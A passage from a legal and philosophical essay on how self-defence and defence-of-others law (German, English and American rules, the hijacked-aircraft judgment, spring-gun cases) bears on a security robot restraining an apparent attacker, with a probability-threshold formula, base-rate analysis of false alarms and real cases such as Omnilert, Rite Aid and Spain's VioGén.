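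Section 32 also requires the attack to be imminent, which means about to happen, happening or still going on. This covers a fist drawn back to strike, but not an attack that is more or less certain to come later. Hefendehl discusses a woman who shot her violent husband while he slept, because she would have lost most of her chance of defending herself and her daughters if she had waited for him to wake. On the usual definition, he was not attacking anyone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since read the requirement fairly broadly, in the case of a man who opened his front door and stabbed two men who had been kicking it and shouting for him to come out.

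The imminence requirement rules out force based on forecasts. If software gives A a 90 per cent chance of attacking B this week, the attack is still not imminent. Section 3.04 similarly requires force to be immediately necessary "on the present occasion". The software's operator may warn B or post a guard, but the defence does not cover detaining A.

The necessity requirement includes some rules that a designer could almost copy into a specification. In Hawaii, a defender who would otherwise have to use deadly force must first try to get the threatened person to leave, if the defender knows that leaving would make that person completely safe. There are exceptions for homes and workplaces. A robot with a loudspeaker could tell B to step into the lift. The rule on confinement matters more in the lobby. Under section 3.04, someone who confines an attacker must take all reasonable measures to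 end the confinement as soon as they know they safely can, unless the attacker is under arrest on a criminal charge. The robot therefore needs a rule for when to release A, in addition to one for when to restrain A.

### When the defender is mistaken

In *People v. Young* (1962), the majority of the New York Court of Appeals reasoned that a defender should ordinarily have no greater right to use force than the person he defends. Young, a bystander, had seen two middle-aged white men pulling at a Black youth of about eighteen, who was crying and had nearly lost his trousers. He hit one of the men and struggled with the other. The men were plain-clothes detectives making a lawful arrest, which the youth had no right to resist, so the majority reinstated Young's conviction for assault.

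Lawyers call this the "alter ego" rule, because the defender has only the same right to use force as the person he defends, and is liable if he misjudges the situation. Two judges dissented. One of them, Judge Froessel, pointed out that New York already excused people who killed in defence of another because of a reasonable mistake, yet the majority were punishing a man who had made the same kind of mistake and only thrown a punch. *Defense of Others* found that by 1995 every American jurisdiction except, apparently, Ohio had abandoned the rule.

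The rule that replaced it can also harm innocent people. After a boys' football game in Seattle, Elmer Ray Penn saw a man chasing his brother with a helmet, and fractured the man's skull with a piece of metal. According to the prosecution, the brother had started the fight by going after the man's son. In *State v. Penn* (1977), the Supreme Court of Washington ordered a new trial, adopted section 3.05 and added a requirement that the defender's belief be reasonable. The judges admitted that an innocent person might now be "harmed with impunity merely because appearances were against him", but thought this a lesser evil than convicting an innocent defender. English law is more generous to defenders, accepting an honest but unreasonable belief if the force would be reasonable were the belief true.

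Suppose the robot comes across A and B rehearsing a stage fight and restrains A. B had no right to use force on A, so under the alter ego rule nobody acting for B had one either. Whoever is legally responsible for the robot is therefore liable, however good its software. Under the reasonable-belief rule, that person would have a defence if the rehearsal looked real enough, and A would have no remedy for any bruises.

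The alter ego rule is easier to defend for machines than it was for Young. Courts abandoned the rule partly because bystanders who feared prosecution would hesitate to help, and partly because it convicted people with no guilty mind. Fear of prosecution won't make a robot hesitate, and its owner can insure against mistakes and pay for better software. The objection about guilty minds is much weaker when the only issue is who pays A's medical bills. It seems sensible to impose strict liability for compensation but allow a reasonable-belief defence to criminal charges. But an owner afraid of having to pay might still set the robot to do too little, and B would suffer.

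A mistake is also harder to defend as reasonable when software makes it than when a passer-by does. Young saw one scene, but the same program may run in hundreds of lobbies. After it has mistaken two rehearsals for assaults, its owner can hardly call a third such mistake reasonable.

A robot may also have more information about how the fight began. The New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Walker* (2015) concerned a man who said that, to protect someone else, he had joined a fight that started in his absence. According to the extract in the New York Appellate Digest (2015), an intervener loses the defence if he reasonably should have known that the person he was defending started the conflict. Most passers-by have no way of knowing who started it. But if the robot's cameras have covered the lobby all afternoon, its owner would have trouble pleading ignorance, even if he never connected the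 cameras to the robot's decisions.

### Proportionality in English, German and American law

In England, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent crime, and section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 sets out how courts judge force used in defence of oneself or others. Disproportionate force is not reasonable in ordinary cases. But courts must bear in mind that a defender may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" how much force to use, and that doing what they honestly and instinctively thought necessary is strong evidence that the force was reasonable. Judges developed these allowances for frightened people. A robot has no instincts and can compare several holds before a person could raise an arm, so a court could fairly expect it to choose its level of force more precisely.

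Under the householder rule, which Parliament added in 2013, people defending themselves or others against an intruder in a dwelling may sometimes rely on the defence even if their force was disproportionate, as long as it was not grossly disproportionate. The High Court clarified in 2016 that the force must still be reasonable in the circumstances. In effect, an attacker's interests may count for less in a home than in an office. The best excuse for this is the terror of being attacked at home, which a household robot does not feel. The defender must also be in the building when using the force, so someone who directs a robot by phone from the office probably can't rely on the rule.

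German law draws a sharper line between attackers and everyone else. Section 32 justifies whatever defence is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or another person, though someone defending another person also needs at least the victim's presumed consent. Hefendehl explains that the section doesn't require weighing the interest defended against the interest harmed. The usual rationale is that the defender both protects a person and upholds the law against someone breaking it. Section 34 covers other emergencies, including those in which the defender harms somebody who poses no threat, and it requires the interest protected to substantially outweigh the interest harmed.

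In the lobby, a hold that did A 15 units of harm to spare B 10 could be lawful under section 32 if nothing milder would work. Shoving C aside comes under section 34, so it might be lawful if it did C 2 units of harm but not if it did 9. The two sections resemble narrow and wide proportionality, except that section 32 barely imposes the narrow limit.

A's interests still have some weight. The defender must choose the mildest of several equally effective means, so harm to A counts whenever avoiding it wouldn't make B less safe. But German courts generally don't make defenders accept a less certain method. Lazar's defender, who could shoot the attacker dead for an extra five percentage points of safety, might therefore be acting legally.

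The requirement that the defence be *geboten*, or called for, restores some limits. *Die Notwehr (Teil 2)* (Hefendehl, 2023) describes it as a social and ethical restriction, which the legislature put back into section 32 in 1975. In one example, a driver wants a parking space where somebody is standing. The driver may tell the person to move and perhaps carry them away, but may not injure them, and a child or someone who believes they are in the right may receive further protection. *Übersicht Notwehr* (Kunovic, Schäfer and Thomas, 2023) says that defenders who provoked the attack are also restricted. It refers to a three-step sequence in which the defender first tries to get out of the way, then blocks, and only then strikes back. A robot could follow this sequence better than most people can, because blows do it little harm, but it also has to get B out of the way.

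The Model Penal Code sets a threshold for deadly force, allowing it only against a threat of death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse. A threshold would be easier to program than a weight, because the robot would have to classify the threat but not add anything up. The Code also permits a defender to kill a torturer, as McMahan does, at least if the torture involves serious bodily harm. The weakness of a threshold is that, in borderline cases, a small difference in how the robot classifies an injury could decide whether it may use deadly force.

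### The hijacked aircraft

The clearest judicial statement on weighing aggressors against bystanders concerns passenger planes. In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. The German parliament had this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind when it passed the Aviation Security Act, which became law in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the air force shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Air force pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, and only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order to shoot.

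Six frequent flyers challenged the provision, arguing that it let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the whole provision void, partly because the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief, and because the whole cabinet had to make the decision in emergencies affecting several states. The court's other reasons concerned the people on board.

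For the passengers and crew, the judges started from the principle that every human life is equally valuable. These people cannot control what is happening or escape it. If the state killed them to save people on the ground, however many were in danger, it would be treating them as objects of its rescue operation, which would violate their human dignity and right to life.

The judges also rejected several arguments for shooting down a hijacked plane. They called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if it is hijacked. They rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live and nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. They also refused to treat the passengers as part of the weapon. They left open whether citizens might ever have to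 sacrifice their lives to save the state itself, because these hijackings did not threaten its existence. They accepted that the state had a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that it could do so only by constitutional means.

By contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court saw no constitutional objection, apart from the problem of powers, to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. The judges reasoned that holding attackers to the consequences of their own choices respects them as responsible people. The attackers have created the need for force and can end it at any time by giving up their plan, which "lowers the weight of the fundamental rights interference". Their lives are worth as much as anyone's, but harm to them weighs less because of what they are doing. This is very nearly a discount based on conduct, and the court justifies it as Montague does, on the ground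 that the harm should fall on the person who made it unavoidable.

The judges also treated uncertainty differently depending on who was on board. Pilots' and cabin crews' organisations told them that an interceptor can see little of what is happening inside the plane, so any order to shoot would rest largely on suspicion. This doubt was a further reason not to shoot when there were passengers, but when there were only suspected attackers, the judges held any remaining doubt against the suspects, because harmless people could clear themselves by turning away or landing after a warning.

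This supports having the lobby robot warn A before grabbing him. But the argument works only if A can understand the warning and respond. A man who is deaf or in psychosis may be unable to, and the robot shouldn't treat his silence as evidence against him.

The judgment concerns killing by the state, so it doesn't settle whether a private robot may bruise C. The judges ruled on what a legislature may authorise in advance, and declined to decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. A designer who sets a policy for every future emergency is in a position rather like the legislature's. On this reasoning, no German statute could let police machines deliberately kill innocent people whenever that would save more lives, even if a criminal court might show leniency to an officer who did so once.

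In McMahan's case of ten attackers and two bystanders, the judgment supports McMahan's verdict without requiring a weight below one ninth. But McMahan thinks that killing an innocent person can be the lesser evil if enough is at stake. The court would not let the legislature authorise such a killing in emergencies like these hijackings, however many lives it would save.

### Police officers and other state agents

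European human rights law holds state agents to a stricter standard than it does frightened householders. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, state agents may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary", for example to defend somebody from unlawful violence. Kunovic and colleagues record one view that this standard does not affect private defence under section 32.

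The leading case arose in Gibraltar in March 1988, when British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA who they thought were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. In McCann v. United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, what their superiors had told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, had not allowed enough for errors in their intelligence, and had sent soldiers trained to shoot to kill.

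The case applies quite easily to machines if software takes the soldiers' place. A robot may respond correctly to the information it receives even though the people who supplied that information and chose its responses are at fault. The same would apply when police use a remotely controlled machine, as they did in Dallas in 2016.

The 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms are not a treaty, but many police forces refer to them. They allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers should identify themselves and give a warning, unless that would be pointless or put people at risk. They should also get medical help for anyone they injure. Once the threat has ended, an injured attacker has the same claim to help as anyone else.

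The American standard for police is looser. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and, with his head above the roof and no view inside, fired two shots and killed him. The justices sent the case back because the lower courts had considered only the two seconds before the first shot, when Felix was in danger.

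For a police robot, this means keeping the whole recording. A robot that rushes at a frightened man may provoke him to shove it, then log the shove as an attack. A log that began with the shove would leave out what provoked it. The justices did not decide whether, or how, to count it against officers when they create the danger themselves, a question that will matter a good deal for heavy machines that approach people at speed.

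### Whose belief counts when a machine acts

Every version of the defence refers to what the defender believed. Kunovic and colleagues report that, on the prevailing German view, the defender must know about the attack and intend to repel it. A robot may not be able to know or intend anything.

Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, reviews Quarck's recent German thesis, which argues that a future AI with human-level abilities should be criminally responsible as an "e-person". Quarck argues that judges already infer people's intentions from their outward conduct and could do the same with machines. By that reasoning, they could infer reasonable beliefs too. Spilgies objects that Quarck first treats such states as something society ascribes to the machine, then argues as if they were facts discovered about it. Spilgies reports that most German authors on the subject reject criminal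 responsibility for AI, both under present law and as a reform.

The dispute makes little difference for a lobby robot, because a defence is useful only to somebody a court can convict or order to pay, which for now means a person or a company. If a remote operator watches the video and presses the button, the operator's belief counts. It is harder to decide whose belief counts when the robot acts while everyone responsible for it is asleep.

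Courts first faced this problem with spring guns. In 1967, Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court relied on section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says a landowner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person.

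The later version of section 85 appears in *"Gunba Control" The Constitutionality of Semi-Autonomous Robotic Weapons* (Szymanski, 2021). It protects the owner of a deadly device only if the intrusion is, "in fact", one against which the owner could lawfully have used the same force if present. Because of the words "in fact", a reasonable mistake does not protect the owner. A guard who shoots a firefighter after reasonably mistaking him for a murderer has a defence, but the owner of a spring gun that shoots the same firefighter does not. The law has therefore largely dropped the alter ego rule for human defenders but kept a very similar rule for deadly devices.

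Some courts are stricter still. In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man had wired a pistol to his garage doors, and it shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old burglar in the face. The man argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been there. The judges refused to use that test in criminal cases, because it makes guilt depend on who happens to open the door. They added that a person on the spot might realise that deadly force was unnecessary, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion". They also worried about children, firefighters and police officers. The Supreme Court of Iowa cites a case in which a spring gun did kill a policeman, who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now makes it a crime to set any such device that can cause serious injury.

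Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, connects Katko's case with security robots, but the comparison holds only in part. A robot that only holds people is not a deadly device, so section 85 does not cover it. Unlike a spring gun's wire, it can also give a warning and has some chance of recognising a firefighter. Szymanski imagines a "Gunba", an armed machine resembling a robot vacuum cleaner, that sends live video to its owner's phone and fires when the owner presses a button. Because a person decides when it fires, the Gunba is closer to an ordinary gun used from a distance.

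An autonomous robot falls somewhere between the wire and the phone. As recognition improves, the Californian judges' worry about hitting the wrong person weakens, but their point about mercy still applies unless someone has programmed the robot to stop when force turns out to be unnecessary.

German lawyers discuss such devices as anticipated self-defence. They usually hold that the attack must be present when the device acts, not when someone installs it, so section 32 can cover the result. But whoever installed the device bears the risk that it will hit a harmless person or do more than necessary. *Digital antizipierte Notwehr* (Trentmann 2018) discusses the digital version, using a computer-controlled automatic gun as the example. *Die digitale Selbstschussanlage* (Trentmann 2019) presents the same problem as coursework for beginners.

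A workable approach would split "reasonable belief" into two questions. The first is whether the robot's sensor data were good enough to justify a hold, which a court can judge without deciding whether the robot believes anything. The second is whether the deployer's belief was reasonable. That belief has to be a general one, such as that the robot is usually right when it detects an assault. Whether it is reasonable depends on how the deployer tested and maintained the robot, and on what the manufacturer disclosed about its errors.

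This could leave some injuries for which nobody is guilty. Quarck concludes that makers, programmers and users who have taken proper care will usually escape a charge of negligence, and sees a gap in responsibility that only punishing the machine can close. Spilgies notes that many writers doubt the gap exists and suggests restorative schemes or technical compliance as alternatives. Human defenders leave the same gap. If a court had found Penn's mistake reasonable, nobody would have been guilty of fracturing an innocent man's skull. The harmless actor in the lobby mainly needs compensation, which a legislature can make the deployer pay without declaring anyone a criminal.

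Legislation on armed machines is patchy. In 2018, the US Congress made it illegal to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without authorisation, with civil penalties of up to $25,000. In 2021, Szymanski knew of no comparable law for armed robots on the ground.

### Equal counting in the law

Anyone who counts all harm equally will agree with much of these rules. The Federal Constitutional Court gives every life the same value, whatever the person's achievements or social status. Unnecessary harm to A is unlawful however badly A has behaved, and under the confinement rule A's disadvantage ends when the danger ends.

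The law gives less weight to harm done to an attacker than to harm done to the victim. If A attacks B, a hold that does A 15 units of harm to spare B 10 would be unjustified if both people's harm counted equally, but it can be lawful under section 32. Judges justify this by A's conduct, so A's job or wealth makes no difference. Oddly, location sometimes matters, as in the householder rule.

The law also departs from equal counting when everyone involved is innocent, this time by giving a person more protection than adding up lives would. If shooting down a plane with 100 passengers would save 1,000 people on the ground, adding up lives favours shooting, but the German judges forbid the legislature to allow it. They see this ban as part of treating people equally, since a passenger who can be killed whenever that would save more lives no longer has the same protection as everyone else.

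The reasonable-belief rule is harder to reconcile with either idea of equality, because it can take protection away from people who have done nothing, if they look enough like aggressors. Bolinger's defence of such mistakes depends on people sharing the risk of them fairly, and the risk is not shared fairly if a robot misreads some groups more often than others.

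## Establishing who the aggressor is, and the cost of error

Discounting an aggressor's interests protects victims only if the robot correctly identifies the aggressor. The lobby case has so far rested on the assumption that A is attacking B without excuse. But B may have just punched A in the corridor and be about to do it again, which would make A the defender. A may also be a plain-clothes detective making a lawful arrest, like the men Young fought in New York, or the two may be rehearsing or sparring.

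Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. If A and B are rehearsing, the hold does A 5 units of harm without protecting anyone. If A is defending himself, the hold does him the same 5 units of harm and stops him from protecting himself against B, who may do him another 10. A robot that discounts harm to A would then be discounting harm to the victim.

Knowing who struck first helps but doesn't settle who the aggressor is. People may defend themselves before a blow lands, so the first to strike may be the defender. Someone who started a fight may have given up and be backing away when the other person comes after him. An insult doesn't justify throwing a punch, but someone pulling a knife may.

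Extra information can even lead a robot to defend the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of McMahan's in which a homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped. The murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing about the escape, rings her bell to ask for a phone because his car has broken down nearby. She takes aim at him. A robot with the news report and good face recognition would side with her, while one that saw only the last few seconds would see a woman pointing a shotgun at an unarmed man and correctly defend him.

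Sometimes the robot doesn't have to decide who the aggressor is. Stepping between A and B protects whichever of them is the victim and does little harm to either. But to hold one of them, the robot has to decide which one is the aggressor.

### How sure the robot must be

Let p be the probability that A really is an aggressor, given everything the robot has recorded. F is the harm that the hold does to A, V is the harm that B faces, and s is the chance that the hold prevents it. Harm to a real aggressor has weight w, and harm to an innocent person whom the robot wrongly holds has weight k. If A is an aggressor, the hold saves B an expected sV units at a cost of wF. If A is harmless, it saves nothing and costs kF. The hold is worthwhile when p(sV − wF) is greater than (1 − p)kF, which is the same as

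p > Fk / (sV + F(k − w))

Suppose F and V have their usual values of 5 and 10 units, and the hold has an 80 per cent chance of working. If everyone's harm has a weight of 1, the robot needs to be 63 per cent sure that A is the aggressor before it holds A. If harm to real aggressors has a weight of 0.25 instead, the threshold falls to 43 per cent, so the robot may hold A even when A is probably harmless. Keeping that weight but giving harm to wrongly held people a weight of 5 raises the threshold to 79 per cent.

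So a discount meant for guilty people also puts innocent people at greater risk, because it makes each intervention look more worthwhile and the robot intervenes more often. Somebody could accept every argument for discounting A's interests and still object to this. The remedy is to raise k along with the discount. In this example, a k of 2.25 brings the threshold back to 63 per cent. The choice of k also has more influence than the choice of w, since ignoring aggressors' interests completely would lower the threshold only to 38 per cent, while a large enough k can raise it as close to 100 per cent as the designer likes.

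B is innocent too, and she could fairly ask why k should be more than 1, and why 1 unit of harm to a wrongly held person should count as much as 5 units to her. The usual answer is that the robot would be doing the harm to the person it holds but only allowing the harm to B. *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger, 2019) uses this distinction to argue that a defender facing about as much harm as she would inflict may not strike unless the stranger is several times more likely to be an aggressor than not. At odds of four to one, the threshold would be 80 per cent.

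An obvious reply is that people may favour their own lives. Bolinger answers with a case in which a villain locks a defender in a room with a man called Alan. If both are alive in five minutes, the villain will toss a coin to decide whether to kill the defender. Bolinger thinks it would be wrong for her to kill Alan to escape the coin toss, even if she is 60 per cent confident that he arranged the whole thing. Killing him would save half a life on average, but with a 40 per cent chance of killing an innocent man. If a guilty Alan's life counted for nothing, Bolinger's verdict would require a k above 1.25. A robot can't claim to be favouring its own life, so its k should be higher still.

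The right k also depends on what kind of mistake the robot is likely to make. If A turns out to be the defender, the mistake counts as 15 units instead of 5, so k is 3. If aggressors are weighted at 0.25, the threshold is then 69 per cent.

The stakes can matter more than either weight. If B faces death, counted earlier as 1,000 units of harm, the threshold at equal weights drops to 0.6 per cent. Even with a w of 0.25 and a k of 5, it is only 3 per cent, and a robot acting at that threshold would seize about 32 harmless people for every murderer. That might be tolerable if a seizure did only 5 units of harm. But when armed police respond, F has to include the chance that they shoot somebody, and a 1 in 100 chance of a death would add 10 units.

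Defenders nearly always act before the harm they fear, so they act on a forecast. Philosophers have given designers little help with these numbers. In *Self-Defense*, Alexander (2011) complained that almost none of the enormous literature addressed how probable the attack, its consequences or the attacker's guilt had to be. Bolinger has since done some of this work. The legal test of reasonable belief doesn't specify a percentage either.

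Alexander's list also shows that the formula treats only the attack as uncertain, although V, s and w are guesses too. Suppose the robot can't tell whether A is drunk and culpable (a weight of 0.25) or in psychosis (a weight of 1). If the two are equally likely, the average weight is 0.625, and the threshold is 51 per cent when k is 1.

### Why most alarms are false

A threshold is useful only if the robot's estimate of p is about right, and people tend to overestimate p because they forget how rare attacks are. Suppose attacks occur in 1 scene in 100,000, and the software detects 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 harmless scene in 1,000. In ten million scenes, it will detect 95 of the 100 attacks. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless scenes, so only 0.94 per cent of its roughly 10,095 alarms will be real.

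Detecting every attack would raise that figure only to 0.99 per cent. The number of false alarms has to fall substantially.

| Weights | Confidence needed for a hold | Harmless scenes the software may flag |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, k = 1 | 63 per cent | 1 in 175,000 |
| w = 0.25, k = 1 | 43 per cent | 1 in 78,000 |
| w = 0.25, k = 5 | 79 per cent | 1 in 390,000 |

The same software would do much better outside a rough nightclub. If attacks occurred in 1 scene in 1,000, about 49 per cent of its alarms would be real, which is enough for a hold at one of these settings but not at the other two. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a buyer therefore needs to know how often attacks happen in the building as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

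A second check can help a great deal. If another program with the same error rates examined every flagged scene, and its mistakes were independent of the first program's, around 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But two programs trained on similar footage will probably make some of the same mistakes. A person watching the video may be a better second check, and a 0.94 per cent chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify asking someone to look.

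### Alarms that people acted on

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged Taki Allen, a sixteen-year-old holding a packet of Doritos, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and safety staff and a police representative reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7.17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway, and the officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7.23.

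Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. According to their complaint, as summarized in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The software had flagged only Allen's hand, but the response harmed his friends, who were bystanders, about as much as it harmed him.

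The complaint also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent, which would clear every threshold in the table. But a score of 90 per cent is a true probability only if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be guns. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Maryland's education inspector general found that over two years Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. Unless nearly all the other alerts scored far lower, 90 per cent can't have been the real chance that a pupil had a gun.

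These figures closely resemble the base-rate example, but Matthews rightly warns against concluding that the software was wrong 99 per cent of the time, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

The human check worked here, and p fell almost to zero within two minutes, but the police acted on the estimate from 7.04. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general found that people who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal had enlarged the picture, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. A rule that nobody can forward an alert without seeing its current status would probably have fixed this problem, but better image recognition would not have.

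The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes moving objects and not race or gender. That reasoning is weak, since a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Checking for such bias requires comparing error rates across groups. Allen's grandfather suggested that the principal might not have called anyone if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could confirm or rule out.

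Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error. In January 2025, a seventeen-year-old shot dead a sixteen-year-old pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville, and an injured student alleges that the software failed to detect the handgun beforehand. The court has not ruled on the allegation. Lowering the alert threshold would detect more guns but also flag more harmless items, such as crisps.

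Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used software to compare customers' faces with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of crimes in its shops. After a match, staff often had orders to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that the software had matched a single photo more than 900 times within five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another photo, uploaded by staff in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles. The FTC also alleged, according to EFF, a digital rights group, that staff searched an eleven-year-old girl after a false match.

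Some of these errors were obvious without statistics. For example, four alerts placed one person in both New York and California within 24 hours. But the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or kept a proper record of which alerts were right, so its managers couldn't have estimated p. Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security in its shops.

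Even a correct match would have shown only that Rite Aid had suspected the person before. Somebody who stole shampoo last year and is now collecting a prescription poses no threat to anyone. In the formula, p is the chance that A is an aggressor now, which may be far lower than the chance that the software has recognised A's face.

### Forecasting violence by a known person

In domestic violence cases, the police usually know who the aggressor is but not what he will do next. Since 2007, Spain has used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will be violent again. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers fill in a questionnaire. It covers 35 indicators, according to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026). The resulting risk level determines how much police protection she gets.

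The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government overhauled the system after questions about its effectiveness. The new version, VioGén 2, started running in October 2024. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) describes an accompanying police protocol, in force from July 2025, that adds indicators and recalibrates the algorithms. According to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), it also no longer classes any woman as "no risk". That seems an obvious improvement, because no questionnaire result is grounds for setting p to zero for somebody who has just reported an assault.

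*VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026. Of these, 83.7 per cent were at low risk, 1,026 were at high risk and 20 were at extreme risk. By 23 November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. Thirteen of the women had reported violence before, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died.

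Even if all thirteen women had open cases, that is about 1 death for every 8,200 cases. VioGén separately marks cases with signs of very serious or lethal violence, and there were 14,037 of these in October. If all thirteen had been in this smaller group, more than 99.9 per cent of the women in it would still have survived. The other warnings weren't necessarily false alarms, since many of the men may commit serious violence short of killing, and police protection has presumably prevented some deaths. But a list this long couldn't justify locking up every man on it to prevent murders.

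The police can do a lot without restraining the man. Phoning the woman or patrolling her street hardly harms him, so F is close to zero and a small p is enough. Restraining orders and electronic tags restrict him much more, and judges decide on those case by case. It makes sense to demand better evidence for measures that restrict the apparent aggressor than for measures that only help the victim.

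For the eight women with restraining orders, better forecasting alone might have changed little, because the authorities already knew there was a danger. The weak point was s, the chance that acting prevents the harm. Spain's specialist prosecutor has called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are either overloaded or have not been set up yet. Annual deaths are too few, and depend on too many other factors, to show whether the revised algorithm predicts better than the old one. A proper evaluation would compare reported new assaults at each risk level, adjusting for the protection each woman received.

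### Whether group statistics should count as evidence

If base rates matter this much, one could argue that a robot should use different ones for different people. Men commit most violent crime, so the robot would be readier to suspect a man. People sometimes make the same argument about race to excuse a defender who has mistakenly shot somebody. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* describes an apparent conflict between good statistical practice, which seems to require using what we know about a person's group, and morality, which seems to forbid it.

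Bolinger thinks most of the conflict disappears once people do the statistics properly. In 2015, men committed about 80 per cent of violent crimes in the United States. But even if a different man committed each of those crimes, only about 955,000 of 158 million American men, or 0.6 per cent, were violent that year. Learning that a stranger is a man should therefore hardly increase anyone's confidence that he is an aggressor. That figure also covers a whole year, whereas a defender needs to know what the stranger is about to do now.

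Another difficulty is choosing which group to judge a person by. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a harmless person and 99 assassins form a group that is 99 per cent assassins. Using a group's average requires some reason to think that membership is connected with choosing violence. Bolinger considers whether the connection could come from biology, from people inclined to violence choosing to join, or from pressure by other members. She argues that none of these connects race with violence, though she allows that pressure on men to be aggressive might make gender relevant.

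A defender can also learn nothing new from group statistics. Bolinger imagines a fleet of nine minivans and one motorcycle, in which 90 per cent of the vehicles are very safe. Someone looking at the motorcycle learns nothing about its safety from that figure. Likewise, if the robot has already considered the time, the place and A's movements, knowing A's group may add nothing.

An important objection, which Bolinger takes seriously, is that a statistic too weak to justify force by itself might still decide a borderline case. Suppose the other evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that A is attacking B, just short of the 63 per cent needed at equal weights. If taking A's group into account multiplied the odds by 1.2, the probability would rise to 64 per cent. The robot would then hold A but leave alone somebody from another group who had behaved in the same way.

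This objection is stronger against a machine than against a person. Bolinger says that careful statistical analysis could separate what a group statistic adds from what a defender already knows, but doubts that anyone could do it on the spot. Software could, so her case depends more on her remaining arguments.

One of them concerns who bears the mistakes. If people treat Alan's race and build as signs of danger, he runs a higher risk of a mistaken response wherever he goes, including in hotels, in shops and when hailing a cab. Bolinger counts this as an extra wrong, which grows with the statistic's influence. In the example above, raising k from 1 to 1.08 for members of A's group would cancel the statistic's effect, but leaving the statistic out would be simpler. The argument is stronger for software that runs in many buildings.

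A critic could answer that the risk of being a victim also varies between groups. If attackers mostly choose victims from their own neighbourhood or group, ignoring a useful statistic may leave members of that group less safe. This gives some support for using the statistic in measures that impose little on people, such as deciding where to put a guard. It is a much weaker argument for using it to justify holding people, because the statistic adds so little to what the robot can see.

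Bolinger's other argument is that nobody should lose protection because of something they can't control. This fits the idea that only conduct should reduce a person's weight, but it may be too broad. The murderer's twin can't control his face, yet it still seems reasonable for the homeowner to be alarmed by it. Bolinger also admits that the argument is hard to reconcile with theories that make a person's rights depend on the defender's evidence. One possible solution is to distinguish evidence about a particular person, such as a description of an escaped prisoner, from averages about a group. Many people would accept an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time, but would not convict someone because 80 per cent of their group is guilty. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger suggests that the difference comes from the stakes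 of error and not from a deep defect in statistics.

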